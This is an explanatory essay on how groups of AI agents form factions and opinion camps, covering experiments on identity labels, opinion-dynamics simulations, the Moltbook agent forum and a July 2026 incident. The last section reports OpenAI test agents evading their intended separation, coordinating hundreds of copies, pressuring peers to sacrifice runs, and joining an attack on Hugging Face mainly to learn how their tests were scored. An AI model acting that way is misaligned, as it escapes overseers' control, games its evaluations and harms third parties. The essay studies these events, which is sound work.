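Anthropic's sellers and programming agents had practical reasons to unite or fight. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents also divide over what Madison called frivolous distinctions. They changed only what the agents could see of one another's identity.

### Two games with no reward for taking sides

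The agents came from five model families with public weights: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Groups of 9 agents drew on three families, groups of 12 on four, and groups of 25 on five. All the agents from one family ran on the same model, so each family was in effect a group of copies. In half of the set-ups the families had equal numbers of agents, and in the other half one family had more than the others.

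In both games, every agent voted in each round, then sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. In the first game, the group had to elect a leader to speak to humans on its behalf. It succeeded if at least three quarters of the agents voted for the same candidate within 20 rounds. In the second game, the agents voted to remove members one at a time, and each removal took about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it shrank to the size of the smallest original family within 20 rounds, or 30 for the largest groups. Agents had no private goals or rewards, and the instructions included no suggestion that they take sides.

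In some games, the agents saw only one another's numbers. In others, each agent's true model family appeared beside its number. The researchers also shuffled the labels, so a Qwen agent might be labelled Gemma, both to itself and to the others. Finally, they replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, in case the families' reputations influenced the agents. They ran 50 games for each combination.

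### How the researchers measured a faction

The measure tracks how often agents follow each other's votes. If agent A sends its vote to agent B four times, and B casts that same vote in the next round three of those times, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.75. The researchers compared the average strength of links between agents with the same label and between agents with different labels, counting pairs that never made contact as zero. In nine-agent removal games with true labels and equal families, links within a family were on average 4.7 times as strong as links between families.

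A separate program, which did not use the labels, then looked for communities of agents that often adopted one another's votes. The researchers scored how well these communities matched the labels, where about 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a complete match. They reported factions only if a set-up passed statistical tests on both the links and the communities.

All 24 set-ups with true or shuffled family names showed factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Scores without labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With true labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in elections and from 0.55 to 0.76 in removal games.

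When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions followed the false labels, so copies of the same model sided against each other and with different models that shared their label. The communities matched the true families well enough to count as factions in only two set-ups, and in both the shuffling had unavoidably given every member of one family the same false label. Colours had the same effect, and shuffled colours produced the highest score, 0.95.

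The agents also talked about the labels. In 12-agent elections with true labels, about 60% of messages named a model family, compared with none in games without labels. One Qwen agent that the researchers had labelled as GPT told a "fellow Gpt agent" that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence". It probably couldn't tell that its label was false. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked the models which family they belonged to, they answered correctly only 35% of the time without a label, and when given a false label they repeated it 78% of the time.

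### What the factions cost

Labelled groups took 30% more rounds on average than unlabelled groups and generated 55% more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups. In removal games, labels lowered the success rate from 100% to 89% for groups of nine and from 82.5% to 50% for groups of 12. The averages for rounds and success leave out the removal games with 25 agents. No labelled group completed those games, and only 8 of 100 unlabelled groups did.

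The voting rules help explain why factions were so harmful. A leader of nine agents needs seven votes, so even two united families of three fall one vote short. In the removal game, two families can expel the third, but each then has only three votes, and a removal takes four. The game can finish only if an agent votes against its own family.

Labels also made groups less accurate. In a third task, groups elected a leader whose answer to a graduate-level science question became the group's answer. Labelled groups of nine were right 75% of the time, and unlabelled ones 82%. In one game, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It then adopted the wrong answer, and the group elected its candidate.

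### The same experiment with people

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people divide in much the same way. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe in *Minimal Group Effect* how Henri Tajfel and colleagues asked teenagers to estimate numbers of dots or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then assigned them to groups at random but told them the groups reflected their answers. Each teenager divided money between others, knowing only which group each recipient was in. Most favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total that everyone received. According to the original report, *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, the clearest effect was that they tried to maximise the difference between the groups.

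In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979), Tajfel and Turner stressed that this happened without any conflict of interest or earlier hostility. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a study that found the effect in all 20 countries it covered, although its size varied. Reminding people of loyalty or competition strengthens the effect, and emphasising equality weakens it.

The comparison is limited because Tajfel's teenagers chose privately and never discussed their choices, while the agents campaigned for up to 30 rounds, which gave a slight initial preference time to grow. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of growth with simple learning programs that come to trust those that agree with them and to learn from those they trust. Even when an arbitrary label biased only some of the programs,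 trust throughout the population could come to follow the labels. The outcome depended on how strong the bias was and how many programs had it.

*The minimal group paradigm*, a preliminary study of people, found no discrimination when there were three groups instead of two, perhaps because three groups make it harder to think in terms of "us" and "them". The agents formed factions with three, four and five labels, so they may have divided for a different reason.

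### Whether the agents were loyal

The removal game may have encouraged coalitions. Each agent's instructions included "You WIN" if few enough agents remained, but did not specify whether removed agents would win too. An agent could reasonably have read this as a contest to survive and looked for allies. The winning size also allowed exactly one of the smallest families to survive. Factions also formed in elections and on the science questions, where survival was not at stake, but they were weaker.

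A label may also be useful to an agent that feels no loyalty to it. An agent that needs partners can start with those who share its label, because the label is a focal point that others are likely to notice too. Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues describe a similar theory of human favouritism in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, which holds that people cooperate with their own group because they expect its members to do the same. Here each label gave its holders a different focal point, which helped them find allies but made it harder for all the agents to agree. A single focal point shared by all of them should have made agreement faster.

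Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested loyalty more directly by splitting groups of eight agents, all running on the same model, into two teams with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a teammate and a member of the other team, then made a series of separate decisions. When they had nothing to lose by giving, the team name alone led agents on 12 models to give teammates more, typically by about six points. When agents could keep the points for themselves, the gap shrank to about two. Agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games also lost nothing by voting for a teammate, so those games may overstate how much labels would divide agents that had something to lose.

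The agents' favouritism depended mostly on what they had seen others do. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models that Chen tested, ten rounds of shared history widened the gap by about 3.5 to 8 points. Chen then replaced the real histories with invented ones. When these showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When they showed an agent's own team favouring the other team, the agent did so too, on all 15 models. This looks more like conformity than attachment, and it suggests a faction could dissolve if its members saw each other treating outsiders well.

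Newer models may be less likely to start factions. The models in Del Giudice and colleagues' games were fairly small, whereas Chen tested some of the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also shared equally. But when given an invented history of favouritism, GPT-6 Astra gave teammates 5.6 points more than outsiders, and Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Only Opus 5.5 showed little favouritism, with a gap of 0.8 points. A society of copies of these models might stay united if it began fairly, but a few partisan members or a forged record could still divide it.

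Reasoning before answering can also reduce the effect of labels in some situations. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 models questions after seven other agents had all given the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label, 16.7% when the seven had the same label as the model, and 7.6% when the seven had a different one. In an experiment with people, the figures were 32%, 58% and 8%. Asking the models to reason first removed most of the labels' effect. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents reasoned at length and still formed factions, perhaps because a label was useful for gathering votes in their games.

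### Clans that recognise their own

Members of Hanson's clans would share memories, and often property and political interests, so they would have stronger reasons to favour each other than agents that share only a colour. The experiments may therefore understate how readily real clans would become factions.

AI models already show some preference for their own kind when they judge work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that every model favoured its own output to some degree. Models based on Qwen also tended to favour one another. Such results need careful interpretation because a model that gives better answers is right to prefer them, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. But quality cannot explain the word-association tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), in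 which models linked positive words with their own names and companies. When the researchers told a model it was a different model, its preference shifted to the new identity, much as the factions followed false labels.

A clan whose members relied on labels would be easy to infiltrate, because anyone could adopt them. It would also be easy to divide, because an employer or ruler who feared it could give its members different titles and let them compete. This tactic worked on copies of AI models, most of which had little idea what they were. Copies of an uploaded person would remember their common origin, which might protect them, though years in rival jobs could weaken that protection.

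Factions also weaken one of the main defences against shared error, which is to include members that think differently. In classic experiments, people resisted a mistaken majority much more easily when one ally gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues gave a model such an ally. When the majority shared the model's label and the ally did not, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it had no ally. A clan that has made a mistake might become more attached to it when a member of another clan points it out.

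### Whether hiding identity would work

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend telling agents only what they need to know about one another's abilities. The program that coordinates the agents can keep a private record of which model each one runs on, so that people can still trace faults. This is easy to do with today's agents, since it often means deleting a few words from their instructions, and it prevented factions in every set-up the researchers tested.

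Hiding group membership would be harder in a lasting society, because members remember who belongs to which group. When Chen hid the team names but left the agents' own names visible, many models kept favouring their teammates. Favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models only when Chen also gave the candidates new names. But new names erase personal reputations, which can reduce favouritism. On the 11 stronger models, agents preferred an outsider who had been generous to them over a teammate who had been mean.

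Copies might also recognise each other without names. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models continue their own writing with more certainty than they continue another model's. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models they tested and strongest in the largest. Recognition alone does not necessarily cause factions, since Del Giudice and colleagues detected slight differences in style between model families even in the unlabelled games, where no factions formed. But more capable models might use such clues more. Two copies of an uploaded person could identify each other in seconds by asking about something only they would remember.

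Hiding identity would also remove some of the benefits of being copies, such as the cooperation that Kundu and colleagues found when models knew the other player reasoned as they did. Outsiders, such as Hanson's auditors, also sometimes need to know who is a copy of whom. If only one official could see everyone's identity, that official would have considerable power over the clans.

Where clans cannot avoid recognising each other, it may be more practical to influence how they first treat each other. Chen's agents showed almost no favouritism after a history of equal sharing, even though they knew who their teammates were. Emphasising equality reduces favouritism among people too. A new collective could therefore have its members work in mixed teams and publish how each clan treats the others, before any clan has a record of favouring its own.

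## Opinion camps in simulated populations and on Moltbook

In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, agents divided only when they could see labels. A population can also split over opinions, even if its members have no labels, conflicting interests or grudges. *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000) presented a simple model of how this happens, now known as bounded confidence.

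### How camps form without a quarrel

Each member of the population has an opinion between 0 and 1, such as what share of a budget should go to defence. Two members meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold *d*, both move closer together. Otherwise, neither changes. For example, if *d* is 0.2 and members who move meet halfway, members at 0.40 and 0.50 both move to 0.45, but members at 0.40 and 0.70 stay where they are. Deffuant and colleagues suggested that people may not bother to discuss a distant opinion because they do not understand it, their interests conflict, or they face social pressure.

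If opinions are evenly spread at first, everyone ends up near the middle when *d* is 0.5, but the population splits into two camps that no longer influence each other when *d* is 0.2. This split happens even though, at the start, a chain of members with intermediate opinions connects any two members. Wherever slightly more members happen to hold similar opinions, they attract others from both sides. These clusters grow until no one is left between them to connect them.

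The number of camps is roughly 1/(2*d*), rounded down, because the whole scale has length 1 and each camp draws in members up to a distance *d* on either side. This gives two camps at *d* = 0.2 and five at *d* = 0.1.

Fresh copies would not start with opinions spread evenly over the whole scale. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) treats a wider range of opinions as equivalent to a lower threshold, so if opinions cover only a part *r* of the scale, the expected number of camps is about *r*/(2*d*). Copies with a threshold *d* of 0.1 whose opinions cover a fifth of the scale would therefore be expected to form about one camp. If experience later spread their opinions over the whole scale, the expected number would rise to about five, even with the same threshold. Copies that kept talking would pull each other back as they diverged, so a split seems most likely among copies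 that spend years apart and then meet again.

A few open-minded members can prevent a lasting split. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2008) simulated 192 members with a threshold of 0.2 and eight more open-minded members with a threshold of 0.4. Two camps soon formed near 0.35 and 0.75, but the eight kept talking to both, and the camps merged after an average of 60 meetings per member. A collective could copy this by keeping some members whose job is to hear everyone.

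The opposite happens if members grow more certain as they gain experience. When Weisbuch and colleagues let thresholds shrink with each exchange, a population that began with a threshold of 0.5, and would otherwise have reached consensus, ended mostly in two camps at 0.42 and 0.60. These camps were close enough to have merged earlier, but by then the thresholds were too small for members of one camp to influence the other.

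Camps of this kind can still cooperate. Deffuant and colleagues also simulated members who held yes-or-no opinions on many subjects and listened only to members they already agreed with on enough of those subjects. The resulting camps held unrelated rather than opposite opinions, so two camps would still agree on about half of the subjects and could work together on those.

### What plays the part of the threshold

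A language model contains no number that corresponds to *d*. The nearest equivalent is whatever determines which messages an agent reads and how far they change its mind, such as its instructions, its training, or a feed that filters messages. An uploaded person would presumably keep their human limits of patience and trust. In a large, fast collective, any member would have to choose which of thousands of messages to read, and choosing those they already agreed with would have the same effect as a low threshold.

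How much a model responds to others' opinions can depend on the situation. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured how much five models changed their opinions when a single neighbour's opinion changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved the most, by 0.43 points for every point its neighbour moved, while Claude Opus 4.8 moved by only 0.15. Yet when groups of six agents argued in ordinary language, the groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5 converged almost completely, with final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Groups of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed divided, with spreads of 59 to 76, so DeepSeek hardly responded to a group even though it had responded most to a single neighbour. Testing copies one at a time could therefore mislead us about how they will behave together.

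### Experiments in which agents converge

Yang's main experiment, from June 2026, used two linked communities, one starting with low opinions and the other with high ones. Among agents with no special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size, depending on the model. Among agents given a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour views that support one's own, the gap barely grew, to between 102% and 109%. On all five models, a strongly opinionated agent facing a hostile neighbour either moved towards the neighbour or stayed where it was. Yang concluded that such agents polarise only if someone induces them to. However, the divided DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups show that an existing division can last without any induced bias.

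An earlier study by Chuang and colleagues found much the same pattern, according to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), with networks of agents drifting towards consensus unless the experimenters induced confirmation bias. Yang re-examined that result by starting groups from different average opinions. If agents influence each other, the final opinion should depend on where the group started. It did for debatable questions, such as the merits of remote work, but often did not for settled facts. Groups of Qwen agents asked how much of the Earth's surface is water ended near 71% whether they started far below or far above that figure, so they would have agreed without interacting.

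*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, November 2026) tested whether agents would keep opinions that the researchers assigned them. Each group had ten agents running on the same model but playing different characters, such as a climate scientist or the head of a taxpayers' union. They discussed electric car subsidies for 20 rounds, and after each round a six-question survey placed every agent on a scale from −1 to 1. In a separate test, agents started with neutral opinions and talked for 30 rounds. No group polarised, even when agents could choose whom to listen to.

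The researchers then created groups with five committed supporters and five committed opponents. For comparison, they had the same characters answer the survey repeatedly without discussion. The table gives the standard deviation of final opinions and the share of agents still on their assigned side after discussion.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Still on assigned side |
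|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side, so discussion caused the Claude Opus 5 agents to abandon theirs. Copies of such a model would be hard to split into lasting camps. They would also be poor advocates for a minority, and one playing devil's advocate might soon be persuaded by the others.

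Agents on some models created their own version of a threshold by choosing to listen to peers who agreed with them. In another test, with less committed characters, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues asked each agent to name the peers it took seriously, then let it hear only those peers. Agents on GPT-4.1 mostly chose peers who agreed with them, and their opinions ended with a spread of 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone heard everyone. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol chose peers regardless of agreement, and their opinions converged to a spread of 0.14. When GPT-4.1 agents started from neutral opinions, they never developed a preference for like-minded peers, so selective listening preserved existing disagreements but did not create them.

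Some of the movement happened without persuasion. When these less committed characters only answered the survey repeatedly, the spread of opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. The study also covered only two economic issues and ran most set-ups three to five times.

### Studies in which camps last or grow

Two other studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to offer more evidence of factions. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 991 simulations of a social network, most with 100 agents. The agents ran on small Llama and Qwen models, and each had an assigned personality. They posted, replied and chose whom to follow for 30 rounds, while the researcher privately asked them for their opinions. Most populations converged. In one typical run with very agreeable agents, they ended up split 98 to 2 on gun control. But in a run with highly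 neurotic agents, who are prone to worry and anger, they split 51 to 49 into two camps that lasted to the end.

Populations whose members had nearly identical personalities most resemble groups of copies. On the main model, the variance of their opinions was about 40% of the usual level. About 4% of their replies went to someone on the opposing side, compared with 16.5% in ordinary populations. Bin Tareaf calls them "consensual echo chambers". The network's feed was probably not the cause, because removing its preference for posts by like-minded authors changed little. On one of the Qwen models, however, similar personalities had no such effect.

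Populations that argued more often across their divisions also estimated real-world quantities more accurately. The correlation was 0.41, or 0.24 after Bin Tareaf controlled for the members' own accuracy and variety. Among populations with the same mix of personalities, the correlation was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether arguing with opponents made them more accurate. Still, Bin Tareaf found no sign that a collective must give up accuracy to avoid polarisation.

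In Caticha and colleagues' October simulations of 100 simple learning programs, two hostile camps formed even without labels or bias. The programs learned the opposite of what a distrusted speaker told them, whereas members in bounded-confidence models only ignore opinions far from their own. Each disagreement also reduced trust further, so small early disagreements could grow until each program trusted its own camp and distrusted the other.

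Caticha and colleagues tested whether a language model would change its opinions and trust in the same way after a single message, though they did not simulate a population of language models. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in about 95% of 550 measurements, and its trust in 86% of 712. This seems to conflict with Yang's finding that no model moved away from a hostile neighbour. The difference is probably due to what the models knew about the speaker. Caticha and colleagues told their model how often an analyst had been right on 20 earlier questions. It is reasonable to believe the opposite of what someone says if they are usually wrong on yes-or-no questions, but not just because they are hostile.

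These studies therefore disagree largely because their designs differ. Agents converged when they started neutral or had no strong commitments, heard everyone and had no reason to distrust anyone. Camps lasted when the experimenters gave agents strong commitments or divisive personalities, or when agents listened selectively, and they grew when distrust made agents move apart. The model mattered too, since the same procedure kept GPT-4.1's camps apart and drew Claude Opus 5's together. Letting agents choose their own contacts may also matter. *Agent-based Modeling* cites a study by Piao and colleagues in which polarisation emerged in networks that thousands of agents had formed themselves.

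Fresh copies with no assigned roles resemble the agents that converged. Uploaded people from different clans would be more like the agents that stayed divided, because they would bring commitments, temperaments and memories of who had misled them. Two clans that each judged reliability by their own beliefs could come to distrust each other, as Caticha and colleagues describe, even if neither was lying.

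### Agreement that a minority can overturn

A population may not keep the same agreement for long. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this with a naming game. Two agents each choose a name for the same thing and try to match. Each uses its memory of earlier meetings to guess what its next partner will choose. One name eventually becomes the convention, though no agent leads the population. Populations chose some names more often than others even when individual agents started with no preference between them.

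The researchers then added a committed minority that always used a different name. Once this minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to its name. Experiments with people in similar games support a tipping point of about 25%. Estimates from real life range from 0.3% of a population for some changes in language and customs to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

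Critics objected that language models may have learned about such games in training, in which case the results would show recall rather than a new convention. They also called it trivial that a model repeats a name that has worked before. The researchers replied in 2025 that the memory rule is a standard part of the game, and pointed to the collective preferences and tipping points, which are properties of the population rather than of any single agent. The objection is stronger against claims that the agents invented conventions from nothing than against the finding that a minority can overturn them.

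A digital faction could create a committed minority by copying itself. It would need to add 334 copies to a collective of 1,000 for those copies to make up a quarter of the members. If 25% were the tipping point, the faction could change the collective's conventions long before it had enough members to win a vote.

A minority can also shift opinions about policy. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 agents running on a small Llama model discussed four issues for ten rounds, with opinions scored from −2 to 2. Up to ten of the agents always held the most extreme position on one side. On AI regulation, the other agents moved 0.68 points towards the extremists when there were four and 1.49 when there were ten, compared with 0.02 when there were none. A standard mathematical model, in which members partly average their neighbours' opinions, predicted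 a shift of only 0.47 with ten extremists. On the other three issues, agents moved by 0.66 to 0.78 points even without extremists, so part of the shift on those issues reflected the Llama model's own leanings.

The whole group moved in one direction instead of splitting into two camps. A small minority could change the aims of such a collective while it still looked united. Berjawi and colleagues also found that agents adopted the extremists' vocabulary even when their own stated opinions had moved only moderately, so a change in language might serve as an early warning.

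### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum laid out like Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. The owner chooses a language model and can write a personality for the agent. At regular intervals, the program fetches Moltbook's latest instructions and has the agent follow them, for example by reading posts and perhaps commenting.

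Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called "Crustafarianism", written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a private language. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or roughly 88 agents per account. The researchers could see this because the site had left its database unprotected, which also let people post directly as any agent.

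Moltbook's communities were weaker than they looked. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from more than 120,000 agents over 40 days. The site had 5,400 communities, each supposedly about its own subject, but 92.5% of them covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. Almost 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91.4% of agents who started a discussion never returned to it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe another team's earlier conclusion that agents did form communities around themes, but that team had not examined whether the communities stayed on topic or sustained conversations.

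Attention on Moltbook was extremely unequal. On a measure where 0 means all agents have equal reputation scores and 1 means one agent has all the reputation, Moltbook scored 0.935. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, sorted 90,704 agents by their connections and found 93.5% of them in a barely active outer group, with fewer than 100 agents at the centre. The agents at the centre drew attention, but there is no sign that they could give orders. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested whether influence and shared judgements settled into stable patterns, as they do in human societies, and reports a "stark divergence" from those societies.

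Moltbook resembles human communities in some site-wide statistics, but those statistics don't show that its agents formed relationships. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents, found many of the regularities seen in human communities, including in how activity and popularity are distributed. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found that short chains of contacts connected the agents. But a few popular posts can link thousands of agents who never speak to each other again.

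Open conflict was very rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 0.01% of the links between comments and posts as conflicts, and just 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote. But almost two thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered, so the agents mostly didn't engage closely enough to quarrel. They also failed to police each other, leaving leaked passwords and instructions for cyberattacks online.

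*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they objected when others broke a community's norms, even in communities that were not their own. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more hostility later, but agents usually stopped replying instead of escalating. Agents on a forum can easily avoid conflict by leaving a discussion, but members of a collective that shares hardware or laws could not leave so easily.

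Yee and Koh examined 60,045 technical discussions and found only 164 in which at least three agents collaborated for half an hour or more. By their measure, 6.7% of these succeeded, and the results were clearly worse than those of comparable discussions with a single agent. However, the groups may have taken on harder problems, and the measure mostly rewarded working code.

### How people and spam affected the evidence

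People were behind much of what happened on Moltbook. Li estimated how much from the timing of posts. An agent that posts only on its program's schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably involved. The rest were unclear. None of the six episodes that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous agent.

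The method is indirect, since an agent might also post irregularly because of technical faults or because little on the site interested it. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Most of the agents that returned first were irregular posters, as expected if people were closely involved with them. But promotional language and other signs of human prompting were no more common in irregular agents' posts than in other agents' posts. The percentages are therefore rough, but the finding about the famous episodes is a strong reason not to treat Crustafarianism as evidence that AI agents form sects on their own.

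Spam also distorted the data. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, often within a second of each other, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the site had flagged 10% of posts as spam. Measurements of influence or agreement from the early weeks may therefore reflect scripts run by a few people.

Even the autonomous agents were largely following instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that behaviour changed at once when the site imposed a limit or added a step to the agents' checklist. One redesign halved the number of daily posts. General advice, such as to stay on topic or upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. The agents also had little reason to form factions, because they had nothing to gain or lose together, and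 they could not remember who belonged to one, because they kept no memory between sessions.

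## How 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. Many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike Moltbook's agents, they shared an aim, divided up the work and sometimes made sacrifices for one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack.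 About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had given each agent a difficult cybersecurity task. Many of these tasks turned out to be impossible, so the agents stuck on them shared an interest in finding another way to pass.

### How coordinators emerged

The main group began with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had joined and sent 1,188 messages. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". The agent that had asked for help did not realise it had started the group, and concluded that many agents had discovered one another at the same time.

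About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer. The founder gave it a full set of notes and let it take over. This successor decided that the group needed a way to delegate, and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from the successor, directly or through others. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on the first day to about 5% two days later, as other coordinators took charge of the attack.

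Human groups often quarrel over who should lead next, but this handover was easy because the founder's budget was running out and the newcomer wanted to solve the same problem. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) calls the result an emergent hierarchy, but points out that it consisted only of temporary delegation that other agents accepted. The records don't show that coordinators had a stable rank, controlled resources or could enforce their orders.

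### Rules for shared work

Like Anthropic's game-building agents, these agents often duplicated one another's efforts. To avoid this, they developed customs for managing shared work. An agent could be the "owner" of a file or job, ask others to "hold" while it finished something, or "veto" a plan.

In one case, a team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner did not reply. Another agent had a copy, but wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it for taking over.

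The rules worked less well when another agent proposed a riskier action. It promised to go ahead only if nobody vetoed the plan, then did so after about 40 seconds without a reply. Other agents ignored the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that another agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. These agents could do little except complain, whereas the fishing communities Ostrom studied could punish members who broke the rules.

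The rules also depended on knowing who had sent a message. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action it had not intended. Agents often named themselves after their tasks, so duplicates could have very similar names. Another agent worried that someone might be impersonating its peers on purpose, since anyone could post under any name.

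One coordinator responded by adding a digital signature to its messages, which other agents could check against a public key it had posted. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and together they had signed 429 messages. One of them planned to sign only important approvals and acknowledgements. Signatures make it harder to forge orders, as they do for Lamport and colleagues' generals. But here they proved only that messages signed with the same key came from the same agent, not that others should obey that agent. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

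### Agents that risked their own tasks

Most agents shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and some passed on what they knew as their own runs were ending, when they could no longer benefit. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a few did nothing else. But METR noticed no free-riding of the kind Olson's argument implies, where each agent works on its own task and leaves others to do the work that would help everyone.

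Some agents also volunteered for experiments that might teach the group something but could make them fail their own tasks. In one early case, an agent agreed to try something that might shut it down permanently. It announced what it was about to do and then sent no more messages. Within about ten minutes, the others began warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Other agents volunteered under pressure. The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to take part. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another told it that it had already spoiled its chance of passing, that the results would help hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent's gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness required it to keep its promise.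 METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. A different agent objected that it still had a very large budget and would be giving up its chance. Its peers told it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects were probably close to zero.

Sacrifices like these may have required very little altruism. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end that chance but make each of 100 other agents one percentage point more likely to pass. By volunteering, the agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain one in total. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 2% of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass at more than half of its own. Recruiters therefore had good reason to look for agents that were unlikely to pass.

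Some agents made a similar calculation. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to carry it out, but cancelled it minutes before finishing its task. It put the risk of failure above 10% and thought the group already had enough evidence to be more than 90% sure of the answer.

These agents behaved somewhat like the self-sacrificing copies Shulman imagined, but they gave up only a test result or the rest of a short run. This is weak evidence of what an uploaded person would sacrifice.

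### Who joined the attack and who refused

The attack on Hugging Face became the group's largest project. METR identified 533 agents that had been active in the group for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. Participation rose from about 20% after one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it.

Most agents seem to have joined because they expected the attack to help them. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these agents, 97 hoped to learn how their tests were scored, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 had been assigned work by another agent. METR did not check these classifications closely, but they suggest that the attack depended less on altruism than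 the experiments did.

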